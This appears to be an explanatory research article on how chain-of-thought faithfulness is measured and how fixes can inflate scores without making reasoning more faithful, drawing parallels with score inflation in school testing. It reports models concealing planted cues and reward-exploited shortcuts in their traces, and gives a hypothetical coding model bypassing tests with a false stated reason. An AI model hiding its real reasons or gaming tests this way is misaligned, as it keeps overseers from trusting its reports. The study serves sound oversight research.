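# When interventions raise chain-of-thought faithfulness scores without making the reasoning more faithful

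## What faithfulness means and how it is scored

A chain of thought, or trace, is the reasoning text that a language model writes before it gives an answer. Some models write one because the prompt asks them to think step by step, others because they were trained to. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model works out that the hypotenuse is 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. Writing out the steps often improves the answer, and many people treat the steps as an account of how the model got there. Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way of interpreting the model.

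Faithfulness is how far the trace reflects the process that produced the answer. Nobody can observe this property (the construct, in measurement theory) directly, so researchers use metrics, which are procedures that compute a score from traces and answers. Interventions that aim to make traces more faithful (fixes, for short) can raise these scores, sometimes by a lot. The traces may then be more faithful, or the fix may only have changed what the metric counts. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what each metric counts.

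### Faithfulness and the properties close to it

The usual definition of faithfulness is older than chain-of-thought prompting. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking explanations go with the correct answers, yet the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means a critic can always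 find an input on which it fails.

Completeness is harder to separate from faithfulness, and researchers disagree about whether to separate them. Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to be sound, to influence the answer, and to disclose all the relevant causes, though it need not map one-to-one onto the internal computation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that any short text compresses a computation spread over a whole network, so a trace that leaves out one influence may be incomplete without being unfaithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats sufficiency, necessity and completeness as logically independent requirements. For example, a trace can be necessary for the answer and still omit a part of the prompt that mattered. Much of the disagreement over particular scores is about whether an omission counts as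 a failure.

Monitorability is whether a reader of the trace, human or machine, can catch a given behaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides it into legibility (can a person follow the text?) and coverage (does the text contain the reasoning that the output needed?), and explicitly distinguishes it from faithfulness. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) expresses it as how much better a monitor predicts some attribute of the output from the prompt and trace than from the prompt alone. Suppose a coding model writes that it will bypass the unit tests because they are broken, when they are not. A monitor would catch the bypass, so the trace is monitorable, but the stated reason is false. The evaluation organisation METR thinks monitorability is the more useful target. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative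 Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether traces hold enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR regards consistent faithfulness in all scenarios as a very high bar that most safety analyses may not need.

### Why there is no direct reading

Human raters cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if raters understood the model well enough to judge its explanation, they would not need the explanation. Checking whether the model's answers are correct does not measure faithfulness either, because wrong answers also have causes, and a faithful trace should reveal those too.

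Looking inside the network has helped only a little so far. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation as it added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table for sums of that rough size with separate features for addition. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying digits from column to column. The trace gave them an independent view of the computation, and the model's account did not match it. But this was one small sum, and Barez and colleagues caution that current interpretability tools are resource-intensive and may not scale to larger models. A network also computes along many paths at once, while a trace can follow only one at a time.

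Every metric in common use measures something observable instead of directly comparing the trace with the model's internal process. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, conclude that existing tests, including their own, measure self-consistency, which is whether a model's outputs agree with each other. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because an answer and an explanation could come from different internal processes and still agree.

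### Cue acknowledgement

The most common metric plants a suggestion in the question, such as a remark that a professor favours option A, or a piece of fake metadata containing an answer. This suggestion is the cue. Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023, and Zaman and Srivastava give a precise version. They put the question to the model without a cue and record its choice. They then pick one of the other options at random, add a cue pointing to it, and ask again. If the model switches to the cued option, they infer cue use, that is, that the cue influenced the answer. Only these cases count. A trace that mentions the cue gets a 1 and a trace that does not gets a 0:

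$$F = 1 \text{ if the cued trace contains the cue in meaning, otherwise } 0$$

The average is the acknowledgement rate, and one minus the average is the rate of hidden cue use. A scorer, either a word-matching rule or a second model acting as judge, determines whether a trace mentions the cue, and different scorers sometimes label the same trace differently.

A high score here requires only that the cue appears in the text. A model can mention the professor while checking its work and still choose for other reasons. Conversely, Parcalabescu and Frank doubt that a model always recognises the cue, in which case failing to mention it is weak evidence of unfaithfulness. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* interprets Turpin's experiment more narrowly, as showing that the answer was not a function of the trace alone, since the answers varied while the traces stayed roughly the same.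 The essay also questions why anyone should have expected the trace alone to determine the answer.

### Corrupting the trace

A second family of tests keeps the question the same and alters the reasoning trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, describe four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

| Test | Change to the trace | What the researchers observe | What counts towards faithfulness |
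|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it off after a given sentence | Whether the model still gives its original answer | The answer changes |
| Adding mistakes | Put an error into one sentence and let the model continue | Whether the model still gives its original answer | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replace all of it with dots | Accuracy; in later versions, the answer to each question | Dots bring no gain in accuracy; in later versions, the answer changes |
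| Paraphrasing | Reword the beginning and let the model continue | Accuracy; in later versions, the answer to each question | Accuracy, or the answer, stays the same |

Early answering cuts the reasoning short, and adding mistakes puts errors in it. If the model's answer stays the same, the model had probably reached it before writing the reasoning. The filler-token test checks whether the model benefits only from the extra computation that a longer text allows, and paraphrasing checks whether the exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss.

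Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight multiple-choice datasets. The trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. Dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing barely reduced it. A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did on seven of the eight datasets.

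Low scores on easy questions may not mean that the reasoning is unfaithful. On the easiest science set, the model was right 96% of the time with or without a trace, so it had little need for one. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful. The same model can score high or low depending on whether the questions are hard enough for it to need the trace.

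The tests also reward opposite behavior. Early answering, adding mistakes and the later, trace-by-trace form of filler tokens give a model a better score when its answer changes, while paraphrasing gives it a better score when its answer stays the same. In Parcalabescu and Frank's comparison on three datasets, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 0 or 1% on the first three tests and 98 to 100% on paraphrasing, because its answer almost never changed however the researchers altered the text. A fix that made a model more sensitive to every change in its trace would raise the first three scores and lower the paraphrasing score. Neither pattern would show whether the trace described the model's reasons.

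### One question, two verdicts

An invented example shows how a single trace can contain corruption without acknowledgement. A tester asks a model which material suits the handle of a frying pan: (A) copper, (B) wood, (C) aluminium or (D) steel. Without a cue, the model reasons that wood conducts heat poorly and answers B. The tester then adds the line "An engineering professor thinks the answer is D." This time the model answers D, and its trace reads: "The handle has to carry a full pan for years. Wood chars and works loose. Steel is the strongest of the four."

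This case counts in the acknowledgement test because the answer moved to the cued option. The trace contains no mention of the professor, so the case scores 0, which means unfaithful.

For the filler-token test, the tester keeps the question and the cue but replaces the trace with three dots. In the version that Zaman and Srivastava use, the rule is

$$F_{FT} = 1 \text{ if the answer with dots differs from the answer with the trace, otherwise } 0$$

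Suppose the model now goes back to B. The answers differ, so the score is 1, faithful.

Each verdict follows from its test's rule. The talk of strength and durability moved the model to D, and the filler test detects that effect. The professor's opinion turned the reasoning from heat to strength, and the acknowledgement test detects that the trace doesn't mention the opinion. If the trace had opened with "The professor says D" and the model had also answered D with the dots, it would have passed the acknowledgement test and failed the filler test. A prompt telling the model to mention any opinions in the question could produce that reversal without changing how the model picks an answer.

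### Attribution

Attribution metrics ask which parts of the input mattered for the answer and which mattered for the explanation, and compare the two. Parcalabescu and Frank call theirs CC-SHAP. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. The procedure hides many different subsets of the input tokens (words or pieces of words) and records how the probability of the model's output changes, which gives each token $j$ a contribution $\phi_j$. Dividing by the sum of the absolute contributions turns this into a ratio between −1 and 1. For outputs longer than one token, the ratios are averages over the whole output. The result is one profile of contributions for the answer, $C(P)$, and one for the explanation, $C(E)$:

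$$\text{CC-SHAP} = 1 - \mathrm{DIV}(C(P)\,\|\,C(E))$$

where DIV is the cosine distance. A value near 1 means that the same parts of the question drove both, which counts as consistent. In the pan example, the professor's remark might weigh heavily in the answer and hardly at all in the explanation, and the score would fall.

CC-SHAP needs no planted cue or judge model, but it takes about four minutes per example, and a high value can be hard to interpret. On the three tasks in the main comparison, the highest value for chains of thought was 0.35, which came from GPT-2 on a task where its accuracy was 49% and guessing would have given 50%. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses a related idea based on gradients, comparing how strongly the answer depends on prompt tokens and on trace tokens.

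### Unlearning reasoning steps

Deleting a sentence from a trace does not delete the knowledge from the model, which may fill the gap from memory. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore change the model itself. Their method, FUR, splits a trace into sentences. For each sentence separately, it fine-tunes a copy of the model so that the content words of that sentence become less probable, with a penalty for changing the model's output on other text. The researchers then ask the copy the original question, this time with no trace at all, and see whether it gives a different answer. If $y$ is the original answer and $y^{(i)*}$ the answer after unlearning step $r_i$, then

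$$\mathrm{ff}_{\mathrm{hard}} = \mathbb{1}[\exists\, r_i \text{ such that } y \neq y^{(i)*}]$$

The trace as a whole counts as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. A softer version scores each step by the probability that the original answer loses:

$$\mathrm{ff}_{\mathrm{soft}}^{(i)} = p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M^{(i)*})$$

where $M$ is the original model and $M^{(i)*}$ the copy. As controls, the researchers check that the step really has become less probable, that answers to other questions hold steady, and that general ability survives.

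Across four models and five datasets, the share of traces that counted as faithful under the hard rule ranged from 22% to 86%. These figures cover only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a trace, since the test would otherwise compare two different ways of reaching an answer. Tutek and colleagues describe the hard score as a lower bound, because the unlearning may fail to remove what it targets, or the model may have another way to reach the same answer.

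The score also depends on how strong the unlearning is. Average scores correlated at 0.889 with how much the unlearning had reduced the probability of the steps. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful, but it also means two FUR scores are comparable only when the unlearning is similarly strong. And because one successful step is enough, a trace with more steps has more chances to pass. In a separate study with human raters, the soft scores correlated at only 0.15 with how strongly people thought a step supported the answer, much as one would expect if faithfulness and plausibility are different.

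### Causal mediation

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a changed question on the model's answer into a part that runs through the trace and a part that bypasses it. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) alter questions such as whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, in this case by replacing Vulcan with Neptune. The model writes a trace for each version. Giving it the Vulcan question with the Neptune trace measures the indirect effect, which is the influence of the trace. Giving it the Neptune question with the Vulcan trace measures the direct effect, which is the influence of the question. The trace counts as faithful if the indirect effect is large relative to the direct one.

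The results depended heavily on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 accuracy points and a direct effect of 1.0. GPT-4, the more capable model, had an indirect effect of 21.0 and a direct effect of 30.0. On StrategyQA, where questions require several steps of reasoning from general knowledge, GPT-4's indirect effect was 40.0, larger than its direct effect of 22.2.

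Zaman and Srivastava apply the same division to cues. Let $x$ be the question without the cue and $x_h$ the question with it, let $c$ and $c_h$ be the traces generated from each, and let $p_h$ be the probability of the cued option. The direct effect is the average of $p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)$, and the indirect effect is the average of $p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$. In the pan example, suppose the probability of steel starts at 0.05. Adding the professor's remark but keeping the old trace about heat raises it to 0.15, a direct effect of 0.10. Leaving out the remark but inserting the new trace about strength raises it from 0.05 to 0.65, an indirect effect of 0.60, so most of the remark's influence passes through a trace that never mentions it.

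Swapping traces like this produces combinations the model would never have written, and it may behave oddly on them for that reason alone. But swapping does distinguish an answer that depends on the trace from one that merely agrees with it. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), models fill in a structured intermediate step, such as a true-or-false marking scheme for a student's chemistry answer, and then give the total mark. A mark that matches the scheme shows only consistency, because the model could have reached it directly from the student's text. The researchers therefore flip entries in the scheme and check whether the mark changes to match.

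### The 2025 cue study and the first fixes

The simplest of these metrics produced the result that set off the search for fixes. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (April 3, 2025) summarises a cue study on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models (models trained specifically to write long traces). When a cue had influenced the answer, Claude's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the more worrying cues, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the cue were on average considerably longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity did not explain the omissions.

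In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a cue pointed to. The models learned to exploit the cue in over 99% of cases, and in most test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These rates describe two models of early 2025 under one set of cues. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, had already found that reasoning models acknowledge cues significantly more often than ordinary ones, after allowing for false positives. Barez and colleagues report Chua and Evans's figures as 59% for R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model. *Lie to Me* (2026) later reported 74.8% for R1 and gives three likely reasons for the gap from Anthropic's 39%: more explicit cues, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. R1's published rates for nominally the same property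 were therefore 39%, 59% and 75% before any intervention. Anthropic also acknowledges as limits that its questions were multiple-choice, that planted cues are rare in real use, and that its tasks were not hard enough to force the models to rely on their traces.

Researchers have since tried four kinds of fix. Prompting adds an instruction, for instance to state anything in the question that influenced the answer. Steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it writes, to push it towards disclosing such influences. Decoding methods change how the model selects words, or draw several traces and choose among them, without changing the model itself. Training changes the model's weights.

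In the same study, Anthropic tried training Claude by rewarding correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems. Acknowledgement rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% and 20%. A year earlier, Paul and colleagues had taken a more direct approach with FRODO, a method for training small models whose objective includes the indirect effect of the trace on the answer. They also used an indirect effect to test the result, reported a 4.5% gain in robustness, and separately checked how well the traces helped another model predict the answers.

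## What educational measurement says about rising scores

Educational measurement is the study of how to design tests and interpret their scores. People in the field have known for decades that scores can rise by more than learning does, which they call score inflation. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, quotes a 1951 warning from E. F. Lindquist, an early developer of standardised achievement tests. Lindquist expected that once a test was in wide use, teachers would teach the behaviour it measured and neglect the broader learning behind it. Similarly, a fix may raise a faithfulness score by more than it improves faithfulness, and the methods that researchers developed for schools apply fairly well to this problem.

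### What makes a score valid

A test score is valid if it supports the conclusions people draw from it. Sometimes an outside criterion can settle this. For example, an employer who tests applicants by having them move blocks can check whether the high scorers turn out to be better workers. A test of anxiety has no such criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to validate tests like this. It defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". To show that a test measures a construct, researchers collect many results that this interpretation of the scores predicts and rival interpretations do not.

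In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose it also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Ambition is then an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl add that when two tests of one construct don't agree as expected, researchers can't tell from the correlation alone whether the fault lies in either test or in the idea of the construct. Researchers face the same problem with the frying-pan trace, which passed the filler-token test but failed the acknowledgement test.

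Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* treats validity as one overall judgement about what scores mean, and distinguishes two threats to it. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means something else affects the scores. A test that checks only whether a trace acknowledges planted opinions from professors underrepresents faithfulness, because a faithful trace should also reveal influences that nobody planted. The same test would have construct-irrelevant variance if a wordy model scored well just by repeating more of the question.

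Agreement between two tests is better evidence when the tests use different methods. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe every test as a combination of a trait and a method. For example, scores on an honesty questionnaire reflect both honesty and people's habits in filling out questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske therefore ask for convergent evidence, that different methods of measuring one trait agree, and discriminant evidence, that measures of different traits do not agree strongly.

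Real tests often did badly by this standard. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but they correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same four traits. The classmates had probably rated their general impression of each child. Someone who saw only the ratings could have wrongly concluded that the four traits tend to occur together.

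Michael Kane's argument-based approach starts from what people want to do with a score. The tester writes down each step from the answers to the decision: from the answers to a score, from the score to how the person would do on similar questions, from there to behaviour outside the test, and then to the decision. The tester then looks for evidence on each step, especially the doubtful ones. The professional standards for American testing also tie validity to use. The 1999 edition defines validity as how well evidence and theory support the interpretations that a proposed use requires (Lane, 2023, *Validity Evidence for Assessments*).

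Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2004 for a much narrower definition of validity. In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They considered a test's uses and consequences separate from its validity, however important they may be. Under this definition, a faithfulness metric would be valid only if more faithful traces got higher scores because they were more faithful.

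### Valid for levels, invalid for gains

A test can rank pupils correctly and still misrepresent their progress. Suppose a mathematics course has ten equally important topics and the test covers three of them. Ann knows 80% of every topic and Ben knows 50%. They score 80 and 50, which correctly reflects their knowledge of the whole course, because pupils who are good at some topics tend to be good at the others. Ben's teacher then spends a year on the three tested topics. Ben's score rises 30 points to 80, but his knowledge of the other seven topics stays at 50%, so his average over the whole course rises only 9 points, to 59.

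In the first year, the test was a sound measure of Ann's and Ben's levels because performance on the tested topics indicated performance on the untested ones. The teaching broke that relationship. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) concluded in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* that traditional validation is inadequate for judging gains when people are under pressure to raise scores. Ho and Polikoff (2025) likewise hold in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a chapter in the current edition of the field's main handbook, that validity evidence from low-stakes testing is not enough to justify using scores for accountability.

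A faithfulness metric could be in the same position. Among models that have had no intervention, those that mention cues more often may also be more open about their reasons in general. The acknowledgement rate would then rank those models correctly. But a prompt that tells one model to mention cues could raise its rank without making it more open about anything else. The evidence that supported the original ranking would not show that this model's higher score reflects greater openness in general.

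### How preparation inflates a score

Koretz and colleagues think of a test as a collection of performance elements. The term is deliberately vague, and covers anything that affects the score or matters to the conclusions people draw from it, such as solving equations, reading graphs, or being at ease with multiple-choice questions. In the simplest case the score $S$ and the target $T$, the thing that users of the score want to know about, are both weighted sums of the same elements:

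$$S = \sum_i t_i\, p_i \qquad\qquad T = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is performance on element $i$, $t_i$ is its test weight, and $w_i$ is its inference weight, or how much it matters to the target. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, let the score be any function of the elements and treat the test weight as the partial derivative $\partial S/\partial p_i$. They doubt that anyone can specify the inference weights precisely, so the sum for $T$ is an idealisation. Inflation occurs when performance improves mainly on elements with a large $t_i$ and a small $w_i$, or when it improves on tested elements but does not change on untested ones that matter.

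The framework includes seven ways teachers respond to a test. Three (more teaching time, harder work and better methods) usually produce real learning, and a fourth is cheating. A fifth is alignment, which means matching what schools teach and test to official standards. Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that alignment is not sufficient protection against inflation. Most of the research on inflation is about the other two, reallocation and coaching.

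Reallocation moves effort towards content that the test emphasises, as Ben's teacher did. Ben's results on the three topics were accurate, and the error came from treating them as a sample of all ten. Coaching exploits details of the test that are irrelevant to the target. One preparation book for the Massachusetts state test told pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras's theorem generally had whole-number answers. A pupil who memorised these could find the hypotenuse of a triangle with legs of 5 and 12 without understanding the theorem, so even the result on that one element would be misleading.

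Both methods depend on predictable tests. Over five years, New York's eighth-grade mathematics tests included 12 questions on one standard about applying percentages, and Koretz found that 11 of them took one of two forms. Scoring rules are predictable too, and Koretz and Béguin quote a teacher on the effect of publishing them: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

Fixes for chains of thought, such as a prompt or steering vector that encourages disclosure, can work in either way. The effect resembles reallocation if the model becomes more open only about planted opinions, and coaching if it mentions the professor whether or not the professor influenced its answer.

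### Bringing back an old test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) was the first empirical study of score inflation. It took place in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. Until 1986 the district used a commercial test, called Test C in the study. It then switched to a similar multiple-choice test, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The scores are grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the national median for third-graders in spring and 0.1 is one month of schooling.

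| Year | Test | Status | Mathematics score of the median school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C | District's own test, last year of use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B | District's own test, first year of use | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B | District's own test, fourth year of use | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C | Brought back by the researchers | 3.83, or 3.7 on newer norms |

Official mathematics scores rose by about six months between 1987 and 1990. Scores on Test C, which teachers had stopped preparing for, had fallen by four months since 1986. With comparable norms, the median school scored six months lower on Test C than on Test B in the same year. The 3.7 on Test C is also about what the district had scored on Test B when that test was new, although this comparison is loose because the two scales differ.

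The researchers also wrote a test that matched the content of Test B but included open-ended questions. Because open-ended questions might be harder, the researchers equated the new test with Test B in two other districts, where pupils were not preparing for Test B. Even after this adjustment, pupils in the original district did worse on the new test than on Test B, by 15 percentile points in mathematics and 7 in reading. Overall, the results were less clear for reading than for mathematics. The median school did no worse in reading on Test C than on Test B in 1990, though its Test C score had dropped four months since 1986.

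Kentucky provided evidence on a larger scale in the early 1990s, when it began to reward and punish schools according to their scores on a new state test. The legislature required this test to reflect the framework of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no consequences for schools, so the federal test was a good check on the state scores. Koretz reports that after two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on the federal one. After three years, gains in fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on the federal one. Such gaps were common, though not universal, in later comparisons across many states.

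### Phelps's objection

Phelps (2017), in *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, thinks this research misidentifies the cause of score inflation. The controversy began in the 1980s, when the physician John Cannell discovered that every state using nationally normed tests reported above-average results. Phelps points out that those tests had no stakes. Schools administered them internally, often with the same questions year after year, and Cannell himself blamed cheating and lax security. University admission tests and licensing exams have very high stakes and tight security, and Phelps finds no inflation in them. He concludes that inflation depends on security. Nonpartisan Education Review also lists many studies of test coaching and interprets them as showing a modest effect, not the very large ones Koretz describes.

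Phelps also objects to using low-stakes tests as a check. Pupils may not try on a test that does not count, so their scores would be low for reasons unrelated to inflation. And because the 1991 researchers promised the district confidentiality, nobody outside the project can repeat their work on the same schools and tests.

Koretz and colleagues also checked the effect of motivation in the 1991 study. A few weeks after the official testing, they gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions and no consequences. Unmotivated pupils should have done worse on it, and so should pupils whose teachers had shown them the official questions. The medians came within one month or two percentile points of the official results. This is not conclusive, because recent practice could have hidden a small loss, and the researchers say they could not separate these effects. But a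 small hidden loss would not account for a gap of 15 points.

Koretz and Béguin accept that low pupil motivation is a weakness of separate audit tests, though it matters less for score trends than for score levels. If pupils are equally unmotivated in both years, the measured change in scores can still be accurate. Suitable audit tests are also scarce. The national assessment covers only three grades and does not run every year. Koretz and Béguin therefore propose self-monitoring assessments, which place audit items inside the high-stakes test. Some audit items cover content that the regular items neglect, and others cover the same content in an unfamiliar style. If pupils do much better or improve faster on the regular items than on the audit items, the scores may be inflated.

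*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials, on mathematics tests in three grades where earlier work had already documented inflation. In many comparisons, as expected, the gap between regular and audit items was associated with school poverty and with pupils having scored just below the passing mark the year before, both of which earlier research had linked to test preparation. A number of other comparisons showed nothing. Audit items avoid the motivation problem, since the same pupils answer them in the same sitting as the regular items, but finding no gap is only weak evidence that scores are not inflated.

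Phelps may well be right about Cannell's states. His explanation and Koretz's differ on the cause, but both imply that scores rose more than learning did. Test security also matters for faithfulness interventions, because a developer who tunes a prompt on the same questions, cues and scorer that later produce the published result has seen the test in advance.

### Splitting a change in score

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for faithfulness metrics. Let $\Delta F$ be the change in faithfulness that a fix brings about, and $\Delta S_j$ the change in the score on metric $j$. Then

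$$\Delta S_j = \lambda_j\, \Delta F + \delta_j$$

The loading $\lambda_j$ is how far the score moves when faithfulness rises by one unit. The direct effect $\delta_j$ is the fix's effect on the score by all other routes. (It is unrelated to the direct effect in causal mediation analysis, which concerns the question and the answer.) If $\delta_j$ is positive, it is the score inflation. Real effects may not be additive, and nobody has a scale for $F$, but the formula makes it easier to see what a given result can establish.

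Suppose a prompt raises the acknowledgement rate from 0.30 to 0.60, and this metric has a loading of 1. Faithfulness may have risen by 0.30, with no direct effect of the prompt on the metric. It may also have risen by 0.10 with a direct effect of 0.20, or not at all with a direct effect of 0.30. All three produce the same result, because there is one equation with two unknowns. Testing ten times as many questions would estimate the total increase more precisely but would not show how it divides between the two.

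A second metric can resolve this if the fix has no direct effect on it. Say the second metric has a loading of 0.5 and rises by 0.05. Then faithfulness rose by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10, and the remaining 0.20 of the rise in acknowledgement was inflation. In practice the loadings are unknown too, but if the second metric's loading is positive and the fix has no direct effect on it, any rise in it still means that faithfulness rose. The assumption of no direct effect is hard to justify, because it requires an argument about how the fix and the metric work, and a correlation between the two scores can't replace that argument.

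The method fails when the fix changes something else that affects both metrics. Model confidence is a plausible example, because the soft unlearning score and the indirect effect of a cue are both differences between probabilities. A fix that made the model more confident in general could increase both, since an answer's probability can fall further from 0.9 than from 0.6.

The fix might raise confidence by 0.20 and leave faithfulness unchanged. Suppose the higher confidence raises metric 1, which has a loading of 1, by 0.20 and metric 2, which has a loading of 0.5, by 0.10. A researcher who assumes that the fix has no direct effect on metric 2 will calculate a gain in faithfulness of 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.20 and get the same figure from metric 1, although the true gain is zero. Campbell and Fiske would call this shared method variance, and it is why they wanted methods to be as different as possible.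 The researcher could also measure confidence directly and compare only cases in which it is the same with and without the fix.

### Discrimination

Discriminant evidence has a direct application to cue tests. A faithful trace should mention the cue when the cue influenced the answer, and should not claim such an influence otherwise. Discrimination is the acknowledgement rate when the model used the cue minus the rate when it did not:

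$$D = P(\text{acknowledges} \mid \text{cue used}) - P(\text{acknowledges} \mid \text{cue not used})$$

The second term has two possible controls. In the absent-cue control, the question contains no cue, so any acknowledgement is either the model's invention or the scorer's mistake. In the unfollowed-cue control, the question contains the cue but the model chooses another option. Researchers sometimes compare all questions with a cue against all questions without one. This coarser comparison shows whether the trace responds to the cue's presence, but not whether it tracks the model's use of the cue.

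The choice of control can reverse the verdict on a fix, as these invented acknowledgement rates show:

| | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present and followed | 30% | 80% |
| Cue absent | 2% | 5% |
| Cue present but not followed | 20% | 75% |
| Discrimination, absent-cue control | 28 points | 75 points |
| Discrimination, unfollowed-cue control | 10 points | 5 points |

The fix has taught the model to report what is in the question, whether or not it affects the answer. The model mentions most of the real cues and rarely invents any, so the fix looks very successful on the absent-cue control. But the unfollowed-cue control shows that the model mentions cues almost as often when it ignores them. Its traces now reveal slightly less about what influenced the answer than they did before the fix.

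The unfollowed-cue control also has problems. A cue can influence a model without changing its answer. If the professor's remark raises the probability of steel from 0.05 to 0.40 and the model still answers wood, a trace that mentions the influence is accurate but lowers the discrimination score. Questions on which a model doesn't follow the cue are also likely to be ones it finds easy, so the two groups of questions differ in more than cue use. Because of these problems, the traces need checking before anyone concludes from a low score that the fix failed.

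### How far models resemble pupils

Models are easier to study than pupils in one important way, because a researcher can put the same question to the same model with and without the fix, as often as necessary. This isolates the effect of the fix on the score, $\Delta S_j$, from almost everything else. A child who has spent a year on test preparation cannot repeat the year without it, so the 1991 researchers had to compare different children four years apart and check whether the schools' intake had changed. Minority enrolment in the typical school changed by less than 2 percentage points, but in individual schools the change ranged from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 23.

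It does not divide that effect into faithfulness and inflation, and it can introduce a distortion familiar from school testing. Just as schools can raise their average by changing which pupils take the test, a fix can raise the acknowledgement rate by changing which questions count, because the rate covers only those on which the model follows the cue. Suppose that without the fix a model follows the cue on 200 questions and acknowledges it on 60, a rate of 30%. With the fix, it follows the cue on only 100 of those questions and acknowledges it on 50, a rate of 50%. If the 100 questions that dropped out had contained 10 acknowledgements, the remaining 100 already had 50 without the fix. The rate has risen by 20 points, although the model is no more likely to acknowledge the cue on the questions that still count. The model has become harder to sway, which may be welcome but is a different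 property. Reporting results for the questions that count under both conditions would reveal this.

Other differences make the problem worse for models. Preparing pupils takes months, while a developer can try dozens of prompts in a day and keep whichever scores best. School tests also had a long record as measures of achievement levels before anyone asked about gains, and different tests usually gave similar results when the stakes were low. Faithfulness metrics have no such record, and DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate varied widely between studies even before anyone had tried to improve it.

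### A fix that only helps a monitor

Under Kane's approach, a higher score can be valid for a particular use even if the model's reasoning is no more faithful. Suppose that a company wants to find answers that a planted suggestion may have corrupted, so it prompts its model to list every suggestion in the input. The company needs evidence that its monitor now catches more of these cases, without too many false alarms, in conditions like those of actual use. With that evidence, the higher acknowledgement rate is valid for this purpose. METR's preference for monitorability over faithfulness fits this view. Under Borsboom's definition, however useful the same rise may be, it does not measure a gain in faithfulness, because faithfulness did not cause it.

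Whether the fix helps depends on what the monitor can read. With the invented rates above, it greatly helps a monitor that sees only the trace, because a mention now reliably indicates that the input contained a cue. A monitor that also reads the input can already detect the cue, so it needs evidence of whether the model followed it. If the model follows half of all cues, a mention raises the probability that it followed this one from 50% to 60% without the fix, but only to about 52% with it.

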